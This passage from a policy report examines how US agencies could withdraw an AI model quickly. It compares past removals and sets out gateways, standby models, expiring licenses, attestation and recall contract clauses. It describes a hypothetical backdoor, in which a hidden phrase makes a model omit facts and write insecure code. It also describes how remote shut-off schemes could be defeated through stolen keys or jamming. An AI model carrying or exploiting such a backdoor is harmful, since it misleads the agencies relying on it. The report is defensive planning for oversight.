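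The times are also less exact than they look. There are only eight cases, and some rows of the second table are based on just one. Governments chose several of the deadlines for political reasons, and organizations tend to finish near their deadline. British operators told Parliament in July 2020 that they needed at least five years, and the government gave them more than seven. If it had set a four-year deadline, some might have met it, with more disruption for their customers.

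Most of the completion dates are self-reported by the organizations that had to do the work. For the Kaspersky and network-device orders, CISA could not scan inside agencies' networks and lacked the staff to check by hand. GAO recommended that CISA at least verify a selection of reports, starting with the riskiest.

The FCC does inspect, and has found problems. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. A provider in Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment and paid $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. A company could lose track of a copied model file much more easily than of phone equipment, which is bulky and has serial numbers.

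### Where an AI model would fall

An AI model is software, so removing one would avoid the main causes of delay in the phone networks, such as tower work and waiting for barges. How long it takes would depend on where the model runs and what people have built on it.

Removing a chatbot that staff reach over the internet is most like removing TikTok. Administrators can block it within hours or days and might spend another month finding access routes they missed. The civilian agencies that dropped Claude in the first week fit this pattern.

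If officials knew which integrators' platforms used a model, whether on an ordinary or classified cloud, they could order it disconnected in about two days, as with Ivanti. Replacing the work it did would probably take three to eight months. The lower figure comes from the one agency with a known finishing date for removing Kaspersky, and the upper figure is slightly longer than the Pentagon needed for Claude. An agency with an approved substitute on the same network could finish sooner.

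If an agency holds copies of the model on its own machines at many sites, the 2016 order on network devices is the better guide to how long removal would take. Each site has to find its copies, and some will run in systems that local staff are afraid to change. Most copies could be removed within six months, but the last few might take two years. On isolated networks, no outside scan could confirm that the copies were gone.

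Removing a model built into an aircraft, drone or weapon could take years. Gogo is the closest comparison because its new software needed flight tests and official certification before the old system could be removed. If the model were dangerous, a military could stop using the equipment on the first day, but it would then have to do without that equipment until the replacement model passed its tests.

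The removal of models hidden in contractors' products may have no completion date. Seven months after the Kaspersky order, agencies could report that they had finished because DHS had excluded Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Agencies could also meet a short deadline for removing an AI model if the order excluded the copies that are hardest to find.

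## Technical designs that make removal faster

Finding the product and rebuilding the work around it took most of the time in past removals. An agency can do much of this before anyone decides to withdraw a model, and it can run the model in a way that leaves few copies to find. The table lists eight ways to prepare, what each shortens, and how far each had come by late 2026.

| Design | What it shortens | State of development |
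|---|---|---|
| Gateway between applications and models | Moving applications to a substitute, shutting off the old model | On the market |
| Standby model | Choosing, testing and approving a substitute, retraining staff | Possible now |
| Tests and prompts that the agency owns | Rebuilding prompts, testing | Possible now; government-wide tests in development |
| Records of which system uses which version | Finding every use | Possible now |
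| Weights in a controlled environment | Finding and deleting copies | On the market |
| Access that lapses unless renewed | Shutting off copies the developer can't reach | Partly built in software; secure chips only proposed |
| Attestation and verified deletion | Checking that copies are gone | Attestation on the market; proof of deletion only proposed |
| Switching drills | Every stage | Possible now |

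### The Pentagon's move to several suppliers

In May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael promised that the Pentagon would "never again" depend on one model, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). By then it had agreements with eight leading AI developers. In September, Vincent reported, Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". He said it would have been a mistake even without the dispute with Anthropic, because any single model might fall behind its rivals.

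An agreement with another supplier speeds up a removal only once that supplier's model is running on the network where people do the work. The department had wanted a choice of models from the start, and Michael said it had invited four frontier developers to deploy theirs with the military, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO predicts minimal disruption in Anthropic exit*. But Claude reached the classified networks first, and Michael found that he couldn't simply turn on other models there because each one takes a lot of work to integrate. In June, a month after he announced the eight agreements, the Pentagon was still testing models to replace Claude on its classified systems.

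Adding models was also slow on unclassified systems. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model, and officials said others would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on August 31, 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. A department official said the aim was to prevent "AI vendor lock".

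The platform gives staff a choice of chatbots approved for sensitive unclassified work, up to impact level 5. An office that lost one chatbot could switch to another, but the platform offers little protection for other software. An official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no API access, so other programs could not send requests to its models. The platform could also create new dependence on one supplier. Its version of ChatGPT lets staff build custom GPTs, saved assistants for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. If the Pentagon withdrew ChatGPT, staff would have to rebuild those assistants for another model.

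Having several suppliers doesn't guarantee a substitute for each task either. Rand Waldron, a vice president at Oracle's cloud business, told reporters that the Pentagon wants to "replace Anthropic with four model providers". He expects different models to handle coding, data analysis, supply chains and targeting. If the Pentagon uses each model only for the tasks it does best, it will still depend on a single model for each task.

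### Whether several models make switching faster

Some civilian agencies with other models available replaced Claude within days. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reported on March 3, four days after Trump's order, that the State Department was moving its internal chatbot, StateChat, to an OpenAI model. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to use ChatGPT or Gemini instead of Claude. About 100 Treasury engineers who had been using Anthropic's products to write code moved to tools from OpenAI and Google, and a spokesman told FedScoop that the change had "proceeded easily".

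The State Department switched models quickly by accepting an older one. StateChat went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reported that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. After the switch, a diplomat asking about a recent election could have received a worse answer unless someone supplied the model with newer documents.

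These cases are weak evidence that multi-model platforms shorten a removal, because the agencies that switched fastest also had the simplest uses, such as typing a question into a chatbot or opening code in a programming tool, which people can easily do with another product. In Maven, which is a harder test, Palantir's platform made the swap itself simple, but approving substitutes and rebuilding workflows still took months.

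### A gateway and a record of every call

A gateway is a program that sits between an agency's applications and its models. An application sends the gateway a task, such as summarizing a report, without naming a model. The gateway looks up which approved model handles that task, converts the request to the model's format, and returns the answer in the format the application expects. An administrator can withdraw a model by changing the gateway's settings, which switches every application using that model to another one at once. Without a gateway, staff have to remove integrations "piece by piece", as Scientific American described the removal of Claude.

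Google announced a gateway for on-premises government and business systems in April 2026. Sambi (2026) writes in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that the gateway chooses a model for each request based on cost, speed and accuracy, and logs every call.

In a recall, the log could be as useful as the switch. If each entry records the application, the time and the exact version of the model, a recall team can list the affected systems in minutes. If someone discovers a backdoor, the team can also find the reports and code that the faulty version helped produce. An entry that records only a label such as "latest" is much less useful, because the label may refer to different models in different months. Automatic routing makes good records essential, since an application might use several models in a day without its owner knowing.

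A gateway's common format may not support every model's special features, so programmers may be tempted to bypass the gateway and call a model directly. Those calls don't appear in the log. The agency can block direct connections on its own network, but not in a contractor's cloud account.

If the gateway fails, every application behind it loses its model. It is also an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it could read the requests or send them to a different model. On a classified network, a spy who obtained a log that includes the prompts could see what the agency's analysts are working on.

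### A standby model that does real work

Keeping a standby model, which the agency has already approved on the same network as its main model, shortens the part of a removal that delayed the Pentagon most. The agency can send copies of real requests to the standby model and store its answers without using them, or let it handle a small share of the work. Staff who regularly see its answers learn its typical mistakes before they have to rely on it.

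If the standby processes 100 real reports a day and staff check every answer, they will have checked about 3,000 after a month. If they find no serious errors and the month's work was typical, that is enough to show a serious error rate below about 0.1%. At five minutes a report, the checking would take one person more than eight hours a day. An agency could reasonably do this for an intelligence platform and check far fewer answers for a meeting summarizer.

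The agency also needs enough processors for the standby to take over at full load. It could use them for less urgent work in the meantime, or keep fewer and plan to serve only the most important users after a switch. It also has to keep the standby current. The State Department's users had a substitute within days, but it was outdated.

**A standby from the same family may share the fault.** Developers often build several versions from the same original model or train them on much of the same data, so a backdoor in one version may also be in the others. In the experiments on switching models, the smoothest switches were between versions in the same family. Another version is therefore a good substitute when the main model is overloaded or its developer retires it, but for a recall the agency needs a model from another developer.

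Even having approved models from several developers may not be enough. Rival developers train on much of the same public text, and a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards sometimes defeats another's. If all the approved models share the weakness, the agency has to return to ordinary software or people. Keeping a few staff in practice at doing the most important tasks by hand gives the agency a backup that can't share the models' weakness.

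### Tests and prompts that the agency owns

An agency can keep its own prompts, test cases, correct answers and passing scores in a form that works with any developer's model. When it has to replace a model, it can run the tests on each candidate to see which tasks fail. If an integrator or developer holds this material, the agency first has to obtain or recreate it.

The government has begun to build shared tests. GSA says its multi-model platform, USAi, already includes an evaluation suite. GSA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are developing more consistent ways for agencies to test models on the platform before using them. Such tests can rule out a poor model quickly, but they can't show whether a model reads an intelligence office's reports correctly. Experts in that office have to write test cases for that and update them as the work changes.

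Owning the tests also lets the agency keep some of them secret. A developer that has seen the questions could train its model to pass them, deliberately or by accident. Even secret tests can't cover mistakes nobody has anticipated. For example, an agency that built its tests mainly from Claude's past errors could miss errors typical of Grok.

### Weights that never leave a controlled environment

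If a developer never hands over the weights, there are few copies to find and delete. OpenAI's cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon takes this approach, which doesn't suit sites without a connection to the cloud.

Google has tried to solve this with a sealed server that runs Gemini on an air-gapped site. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the product, which the cloud company Cirrascale announced in April. Dell makes the server, which has eight Nvidia processors and can be installed in the customer's own building. The server holds the weights only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. According to Dell, the model also stays encrypted as it moves between memory and the processors. If anyone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and has to go back to one of the companies involved.

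At sites that can never connect to an outside network, Cirrascale delivers a new version of Gemini by replacing the server. A withdrawal could work the same way, with staff unplugging the server and sending it back, leaving no backup or forgotten test copy to search for. But Google could not force the staff to do this, and the model would keep running as long as the site stayed disconnected and the server had power.

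These protections make the model less dependable in the field. If a base loses power, it loses the model until someone reloads it, and a false tampering alarm could disable the server until a replacement arrives. The agency also has no backup copy if the companies stop supporting the product. Most public information about the design comes from Cirrascale's chief executive, so an agency would want its own specialists to try to extract the weights before trusting it.

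### Access that lapses unless renewed

A computer's owner can block any "off" signal a developer sends to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that expires. The machine needs a new license at regular intervals, and the issuer can stop it by refusing to renew. The proposal mainly concerns governments' control of powerful AI chips, but a developer could use the same mechanism to recall a model.

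Software can already do part of this. *CryptoTensors* (2025) presents a file format that encrypts the weights, so a copied file is useless without a key from a remote service. The service can check conditions before it releases the key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying the key to a protected area of one device, so that neither the weights nor the license would work on another.

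Withholding a new key stops a copy that is already unlocked and running only if the software requires renewal during use, and a determined owner may be able to remove that requirement. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) instead describes a way to lock the model itself, so that it performs well only with a secret key, even after the customer has retrained it. The paper leaves large language models and ways of revoking a key for future work.

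Controls inside the chip would be harder to remove. An update to their built-in software might let existing chips accept expiring licenses, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An air-gapped site could receive each renewal on a physical drive. But the paper calls this approach "very unlikely to be secure" against a government, and the customer in a military recall is a government.

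Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a stronger design that builds thousands of small security circuits into each new chip:

1. A circuit generates a random number and sends it to the organization that issues licenses.
2. The organization signs a license that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance of operations.
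4. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit blocks the part of the chip it controls.

To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of these circuits without damaging the parts they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor. The circuits do not identify which model is running, so if a developer let the license lapse to recall one model, the chip would not run the replacement either.

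Petrie and colleagues propose a guarantee processor, a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and checks everything going in and out. It could be more selective, allowing one model and blocking another, but it is more complicated to build.

No such chip exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and finds that off-switches inside chips still need research and development. Published estimates are that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to come into wide use. A military that keeps its old processors could take even longer to adopt them. Ansari notes that Intel already sells a commercial license, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features in a similar way. It is much harder, though, to make a license that a government can't break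 than one that a paying business will respect.

### Proving that a copy is gone

With attestation, a chip signs a report of the software that a machine started with. Someone elsewhere checks the signature and compares the report with a list of approved software. An agency could use this to confirm, without a site visit, that 50 remote machines had moved to a new model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out that the evidence is only as reliable as the chip's security, the list of approved software and the chipmaker's signing system. Researchers have repeatedly broken into the protected areas of ordinary processors, including Intel's.

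Some AI chips, including the H100, already have attestation built in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft standard for protecting weights against the most capable attackers, would require chips to prove their identity and configuration before receiving sensitive data. Ansari wrote in April that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet work across several processors, which large models require. The eight-processor Gemini server, announced the same month, suggests that this limit has eased, at least within one machine.

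Proving deletion is harder because a report from one machine can't show whether another machine holds a copy. The best approach is to control copying from the first day. If the weights have always been encrypted and only certain chips can unlock them, the agency can destroy the keys, which makes every copy useless, including any it has lost. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could also log each transfer, so that an inspector could confirm that the weights had never left a known group of machines. None of this helps an agency that already holds an unencrypted file. It has to search for copies by hand and accept that it may have missed some.

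### Switching drills

A drill tests whether the other preparations work together. The agency picks a system, routes its work to the standby for a day, measures how long the change takes and records what breaks. It can then switch back and fix the problems without time pressure. The first drill will probably reveal programs that bypass the gateway, prompts that fail on the standby and users nobody had listed. Later drills can also remove the standby, so staff have to work without AI.

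Drills take working time, and some answers may be worse that day. An agency can start with office tasks, test intelligence work on past cases, and include the loss of a model in military exercises rather than try it during an operation. A drill is misleading if staff know the date and prepare for it, or if the developer has engineers standing by. A drill also can't show whether the two models share a hidden fault, because both may appear to work.

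### Fast shut-off and assured operation

A remote shut-off makes a safety recall quick, but it also lets the developer stop a military system while it is in use. Michael feared this after Anthropic asked about Claude's role in the January 2026 raid on Venezuela. He wondered "what if this software went down" in the next fight, or refused a task, and left troops at risk (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit even though it had no kill switch, so a supplier that had one would be in a weaker position.

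Even if the developer never abuses its power, an attacker could. According to Petrie, if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licenses, nobody could issue another license and the chips would stop permanently. An attacker who stole the keys could keep a recalled model running indefinitely. An enemy could also cut the connection that carries license renewals. Petrie's remedies include keeping backup keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign.

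**Shared control.** The developer and the agency could share the power to stop a model, but it is easy to set this up so that it has the opposite of the intended effect. With expiring access, the model stops when nobody renews its license, so the renewal rule determines who can stop it.

| Who has to sign a renewal | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|
| Either the developer or the agency | Only both together, by refusing to sign |
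| Both the developer and the agency | Either one alone |
| Any two of the developer, the agency and an independent body | Any two together |

If a signature from either the developer or the agency is enough to keep a model running, the developer can't stop a system in combat, but the agency can ignore a recall. This still has some value, because once both agree to stop signing, even forgotten copies will lapse. If both have to sign, the developer can recall a dangerous model alone, but this also gives it the kill switch that the Pentagon fears. Adding an independent body, perhaps a government testing institute, would let a developer with good evidence overcome an agency's reluctance, but the body's experts would need clearance to see the evidence and would have to decide quickly. Cryptographers have long known how to require several signatures. However, Ansari found no working prototype of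 a related proposal, in which several parties would have to approve an AI training run, and nobody has settled what should happen if one of them doesn't respond.

Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, a grace period that leaves time to restore a lost connection or carry a renewal by hand but also delays a recall. If a license lasts seven days and the machine renews it daily, a unit that loses contact can keep working for at least six days, but a recalled model can also keep running for six or seven days. With a one-day license, a recall would take a day at most, but an enemy could also stop the system within a day by jamming its link.

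No license length avoids this trade-off, so the agency has to choose a length for each use. An office assistant can have a short license because little harm follows if it stops. A system on a submarine needs a license that lasts longer than the voyage, or it needs to run without one. In a recall, administrators should immediately switch off every copy they know about and rely on expiry only for the copies they missed.

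When a license lapses, the machine could return to an earlier **fallback model** instead of stopping. Similarly, Petrie and colleagues propose that chips keep a minimum set of uses that nobody can take away, which might include running a specific approved model. This would limit the developer's power over the military, since a unit would still have a weaker model if the developer refused to renew the license.

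They also warn that permanent approval is risky, because people may discover a model's dangers long after its release. An earlier version may contain the same backdoor as the version the developer is recalling, and if its license were permanent, nobody could stop it remotely. A safer fallback would come from another developer and have its own license with a different expiry date. The agency would then have to keep testing two models and renewing both licenses, which costs almost as much as maintaining a full standby.

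For systems used in combat, a gateway and a tested standby under the agency's control are probably a better investment than a remote shut-off. They let the agency act on a warning within minutes without giving the supplier a new way to interrupt an operation. But a commander who doesn't believe the warning can leave the faulty model running.

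## Contract terms that make removal faster

A contract can require an agency to answer a developer's warning by a deadline, and it can specify who decides, who helps and who pays. Both sides have the most reason to agree to these terms before they sign, while the agency can still choose another supplier and the developer still wants the sale.

### What federal policy already requires

The main US policy on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-22. Since the end of September 2025, it has required new AI contracts, and extensions of old ones, to include terms that keep the cost of changing suppliers from becoming prohibitive. The memorandum's examples are knowledge transfer from the vendor, portable data and models, rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the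 contract, and clear licensing and pricing.

The memorandum also treats pricing as a source of lock-in. It favors vendors that don't use minimum spending requirements or exclusive discounts to draw an agency's whole budget to one company. Wilkinson reports that the government-wide Claude deal of October 2026 requires no minimum purchase, which would meet the first condition.

These rules help an agency that has decided to leave, but they do little for a safety recall. M-25-22 asks agencies to set, "where practicable", criteria for ending their use of an AI system. It suggests changes in cost, performance, the agency's needs or the vendor's requirements as warning signs, but not a developer's discovery of a backdoor. Agencies must also ensure that the components needed to run a system stay available for as long as necessary. A contracting officer could reasonably turn that requirement into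 a supply guarantee that obstructs a recall.

The memorandum excludes the intelligence agencies and any AI that forms part of a national security system. It would cover a chatbot for a Pentagon personnel office, but not an intelligence platform such as Maven.

A later OMB memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), added contract terms on the neutrality of language models. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It covers a different subject from M-25-22 and does not appear to replace it. The OECD added M-25-22 to its policy database in July 2026 as *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*.

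### Retirement dates and notice periods

A contract should give two dates for each version of a model, one until which the developer guarantees supply and one on which all use must end. A host can enforce the second date by switching the model off. If the agency runs a copy on its own hardware, the contract has to require the agency to shut it down.

Agencies resist a firm end date because they would have to pay for a migration on someone else's schedule, while developers resist a long guarantee because it ties up processors they want for newer models. A year's notice is a reasonable compromise for an intelligence platform, though an office chatbot needs much less. The Pentagon needed 220 days to replace Claude, far more than the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before an ordinary retirement.

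An emergency needs a different timetable. GSA's June draft would have required a contractor to give 30 days' written notice of a planned change, such as replacing a model, but immediate notice of an emergency change, followed by a description of how to repair or reverse it (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The periods in the second column below are suggestions for an important system.

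| Event | Suggested notice | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retirement | 12 months, with the successor available for the last three | GSA's final clause: reasonable efforts to give 30 days with the successor, or 15 for a minor version |
| Planned replacement or major change | 30 days before | GSA's June draft: 30 days |
| Change that weakens safeguards or accuracy | Seven days after the developer identifies it | GSA's final clause: seven days |
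| Evidence of a dangerous defect | 24 hours, even if the investigation is unfinished | Defense clause on safety issues in equipment: 72 hours |

The seven days in GSA's final clause run from the day the contractor identifies the change, as Zava points out, so staff may have been using a degraded model for weeks by then. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any harm the contractor found. For a suspected backdoor, the developer should send a short warning first and the analysis later.

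### A recall clause with defined triggers

A recall clause needs a list of defects that activate it, a person who decides what to do, and a time limit. The defects should be specific enough for an outside expert to check, for example:

- a hidden input that reproducibly makes the model misbehave
- credible evidence that someone has stolen the weights
- test results showing that the model gives dangerous help above a threshold the contract names
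- a rate of serious errors above the agreed limit in a listed task.

The list should exclude commercial reasons, bad publicity and disagreements over lawful uses. If a developer could call any of these a safety problem, the agency would have no assured supply.

The official who decides on removal should be named in the contract and have a security clearance, authority over the system and a deputy who can act at night. A contracting officer can suspend a contract but may not know which operations depend on the model. The clause also has to specify what happens if nobody decides in time, because an official who fears blame for stopping a system may wait.

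M-25-22 contains no recall procedure of this kind, and according to lawyers and reporters, neither does GSA's final clause. The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, but it doesn't require anyone to consider suspension when the developer sends a warning.

The military already has a closer precedent for equipment, a standard contract clause on potential safety issues (252.246-7003). A supplier with credible information about certain dangerous defects must notify the government within 72 hours and follow up in writing within five working days. The duty extends to subcontractors. The Defense Department wrote the clause for parts and systems whose failure could kill people or destroy expensive equipment, so an ordinary AI subscription probably won't include it.

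A developer may resist a recall clause for fear that its warning will be used against it in court. The defense clause addresses this by stating that a warning is neither an admission of responsibility nor a release from liability, and an AI contract could use the same wording.

The clause should also permit steps short of removal, such as blocking answers on one dangerous subject. Other contract terms may conflict with this. Letson and colleagues thought GSA's June draft still prohibited a model from refusing requests on the basis of its supplier's discretionary policies, although other lawyers thought GSA had removed that ban. Any contract with such a ban should exempt blocks that respond to a listed defect.

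### Paying for the move

Transition help should include engineers who know the old system, access to both models at once, and enough computing power to run them side by side. Zava advises buyers to ask when the testing period starts and confirm that the old model will still be running. Otherwise, an agency could spend half of a 30-day testing period getting access.

The simplest way to pay for help removing a model is a contract option with a price that both sides agree on at signature. The agency commits the money only if it needs the help, and the supplier can't raise the price when the need is urgent. Budget officials may still resist, because the agency can't use the option unless they can find the money at that point.

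Who should pay for removing a model depends on why it is being removed. If the agency prefers a rival, the agency should pay. If the developer is recalling a defective model, the agency will want the developer to pay, and the 25% cap on decommissioning costs in GSA's clause is a precedent for limiting the bill. But a developer that expects a large bill for every defect it reports has a reason to report fewer. It would be better to require a developer that reports promptly to provide the successor and some engineering help at no charge, and to reserve larger payments for one that concealed the fault.

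### Extending the duties to integrators and hosts

A recall clause between the agency and the integrator has little effect if the host can keep the model running. Contracts should therefore require each company in the chain to pass on a warning, stop the copies it controls, and report when it has done so.

GSA's June draft came close to this structure. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the draft's separate clauses for the developer, the company that hosts the model, the integrator and the company that delivers the finished product. GSA dropped those roles from the final version, which assigns duties to whoever handles government data. Recall duties should instead fall on whoever controls copies of the model, because a developer that never sees government data may be the first to learn of a backdoor.

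Delays also add up along the chain. If a host and then an integrator each took the five business days GSA's clause allows for passing on a retirement notice, an urgent warning would reach the agency two weeks late, so the developer should be able to contact the agency's security staff directly.

Hosts may object that this would reveal who their customers are, and integrators may not want a supplier talking to their client. Open-weight models raise a different problem, because their developers may have no contract with anyone in the chain. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called GSA's proposed duties for these developers unworkable. An integrator that chooses such a model should therefore take on the duty to watch for defects and remove it. The final clause already offers some flexibility. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor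 can use subcontractors' attestations and records of its own checks to show compliance.

### What the agency keeps and what everyone deletes

The contract should give the agency its prompts, fine-tuning data, automated workflows, tests and past results in formats that another supplier can use. M-25-22 supports part of this by requiring agencies to use their own data for independent tests, and the vendor should not have access to that data.

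Ownership of prompts is less clear. Under GSA's June draft, the government owned everything its staff put into the model, everything the model produced, and custom developments. But the final clause lets contractors keep material that existed before the contract or that they developed independently. An integrator could argue that this covers a prompt it adapted from its own library, and it has good reason to, since reusable prompts help it win other customers. If it won't give up ownership, the agency should at least get a permanent license to use the prompts with a different integrator and model.

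Agencies also need their testing tools to outlast the model. Zava notes that OpenAI scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on November 30, 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agency that had stored its tests there would have had to move them while testing a replacement model.

GSA's final clause requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom developments at the end of the contract, including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", and to document the deletion in writing. In a recall, the agency and its contractors also have to delete the developer's model. Their deletion certificates should identify the version, every location and backup they searched, any retrained copies they found, and any copy they kept for investigators. Agencies may resist signing because they can't be sure they found everything.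 The certificate could therefore require them to state what they searched, without guaranteeing that no copy survives.

### Rules for weapons and cloud services

US law already requires the largest weapons programs to prepare for replacing parts of a system. A 2016 provision, now section 4401 of title 10 of the US Code, calls for a modular open design "to the maximum extent practicable" in major programs that passed an early approval stage after January 1, 2019. In such a design, components connect through well-defined interfaces, using widely supported standards where they exist, so that another company can replace one component without redesigning the rest. In January 2025, GAO reported that 14 of the 20 programs it examined used this approach at least partly. Others cited the extra cost and time. Prime contractors also have a commercial reason to resist open interfaces, which let competitors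 bid for upgrades.

The law would help most with an AI model if the program treated the model as a separate component. A drone maker could, for example, use open interfaces for the camera and radio but build the model into its flight software. Even if the model had a good interface, the military would have to test any replacement in flight. The law does not cover chatbot subscriptions.

The EU's Data Act of 2023 sets rules for leaving a cloud provider, which probably cover many hosted AI models. Under these rules, which took effect in September 2025, a customer can be required to give at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running in the meantime and erase the customer's data afterwards. As adopted, the Act bans switching charges from January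 12, 2027. It does not affect EU countries' powers over defense and national security.

A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has also published voluntary model clauses for AI, updated in March 2025. Under these clauses, a supplier that learns its system doesn't meet the contract must correct it immediately and tell the buyer. This requirement is closer to a recall than the Data Act's rules, which only help a customer that wants to leave, but it sets no procedure for shutting a system down.

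Britain's standard contract for complex government services requires a supplier to deliver an exit plan within three months of the start. An AI contract could set the same deadline and require the supplier to test the plan on a working system each year.

### Why contracts reward staying

GAO has long estimated that operating and supporting a weapon accounts for about 70% of its lifetime cost. A contractor that earns most of its money from this work has little reason to make its product easy to remove, as the dispute over the F-35's technical data shows.

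An AI integrator can also have a financial incentive to avoid or delay replacing a model. Suppose an agency pays it a fixed $4 million a year to run an analysis platform. If changing the model took $1.5 million of engineering, the integrator would bear that cost and earn nothing extra. If the agency paid by the hour instead, the integrator would earn more from a slow migration than from a quick one. A fixed payment for a completed switch, with a bonus for finishing early, would avoid both problems. M-25-22 allows incentives for interoperability, so the agency could also pay the integrator a small fee each year it passes a switching drill.

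Budget rules give agencies their own reasons to delay. Much of their operating money expires at the end of the fiscal year, and they generally can't start new projects while Congress funds the government through stopgap laws. A replacement that would save money over five years may therefore have no budget this year. A 2017 law lets large civilian agencies put savings into a fund for replacing old technology and spend them over three years. Some agencies, however, have said they lack the authority to transfer money into such a fund.

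Rising prices for extended support can give an agency a financial reason to stop using an old model. When regular support for Windows 10 ended in October 2025, Microsoft charged businesses $61 per device for the first year of security updates and set the price to double in each of the next two years. An AI contract could include similar increases. Agencies will dislike them, but they can list the later prices in their budget requests as the cost of delay.

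High prices for extensions also give the developer a reason to keep an old model running, so the contract should limit how many extensions an agency can buy and allow none for a version under recall.

### One clause drafted two ways

A guarantee of supply can cancel a recall right elsewhere in the same contract. The first draft below mentions safety but would make a recall very slow:

> The Contractor shall keep the Model available throughout the term and all option periods. It may suspend the Model for safety reasons only with the Contracting Officer's written consent and after the Agency has accepted a replacement of equal performance.

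The second keeps the guarantee for ordinary times:

> The Contractor shall keep the Model available throughout the term, except for uses stopped under this clause. If the Contractor has evidence of a defect listed in Annex A, it shall send that evidence to the Recall Officer within 24 hours. The Recall Officer shall decide within three days which uses must stop. If the Recall Officer has not decided by then, every use stops except those listed in Annex B. A commander may continue an Annex B use for up to 30 days at a time by accepting the risk in writing.

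Under the first draft, a developer that finds a backdoor in its model can't withdraw it until the contracting officer consents, which has no deadline, and the agency accepts a replacement. If that took as long as replacing Claude did, the faulty model could run for another seven months without anyone breaking the contract. The requirement for equal performance could delay removal even longer, because a model with a backdoor may still do its work better than any safe alternative.

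Under the second draft, most uses would stop within about four days of the discovery. The systems in Annex B could continue, but a commander would have to sign for the risk again every month. Without the opening exception, the developer would still owe the agency a working model, and the agency could cite the developer's ordinary duty to keep performing during a dispute to demand one. The second draft also works only if the integrator and host have accepted the same deadlines.

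### Whether a recall right makes a supplier unfit for military work

Military buyers can object that any recall right gives a supplier a way to stop work in wartime. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic strengthens this objection. A developer with a recall clause could send a warning based on weak evidence during a crisis and force officials to spend three days on it. An enemy could also plant false evidence of a backdoor, hoping the military would switch off its own system.

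Defenders of recall rights can reply that a dispute without agreed rules is less predictable than a recall with them. In February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms, and the dispute then spent months in two courts. Under the second draft, a commander would know beforehand which defects could start a recall, how long officials had to decide and which systems could keep running. The military already receives safety warnings from equipment makers and decides for itself whether to ground an aircraft.

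The reply is persuasive for defects but would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic, which was about permitted uses. If a developer tried to add mass surveillance or autonomous weapons to Annex A, the same argument would arise during negotiations, and the Pentagon would probably prevail under its "any lawful use" rule. Even when a defect is well defined, the two sides can disagree about the evidence, as the government and Anthropic did over how serious the flaw in Fable was. The contract could name an independent expert with a security clearance to give an opinion within a day.

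The military should keep the final decision for combat systems, as it does for the uses in Annex B. The developer would then have a right to a prompt answer but no power to stop an operation, which removes most of the objection.

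## Carrying out an urgent safety withdrawal

Suppose a developer finds a backdoor in a model that the US government uses in three places. A certain phrase, which an enemy could hide in any document, makes the model leave facts out of its summaries and write code with a security hole. Every figure in this example is an assumption, chosen to fit roughly with past removals.

- At a civilian agency, 2,000 office staff use the model as an assistant, through a hosted service.
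- An integrator runs the model inside an intelligence platform on a classified network.
- Forty military sites hold copies on isolated machines. There the model supports a targeting tool, which ranks possible targets for officers to review.

The contracts contain a recall clause like the second draft above. The developer has a day to send its warning, and officials have three more days to decide what must stop.

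### Estimating the finish

A simple estimate of the time to complete the withdrawal is:

*completion time = time to decide and notify + longest path + time to confirm deletion*

A path is the total time that finding, replacing, testing and authorizing take for one use of the model. Different teams can work on different uses at once, so only the longest path affects the finish date. The table assumes four days to decide and notify and 20 days to confirm deletion, and its other figures are also assumed numbers of days.

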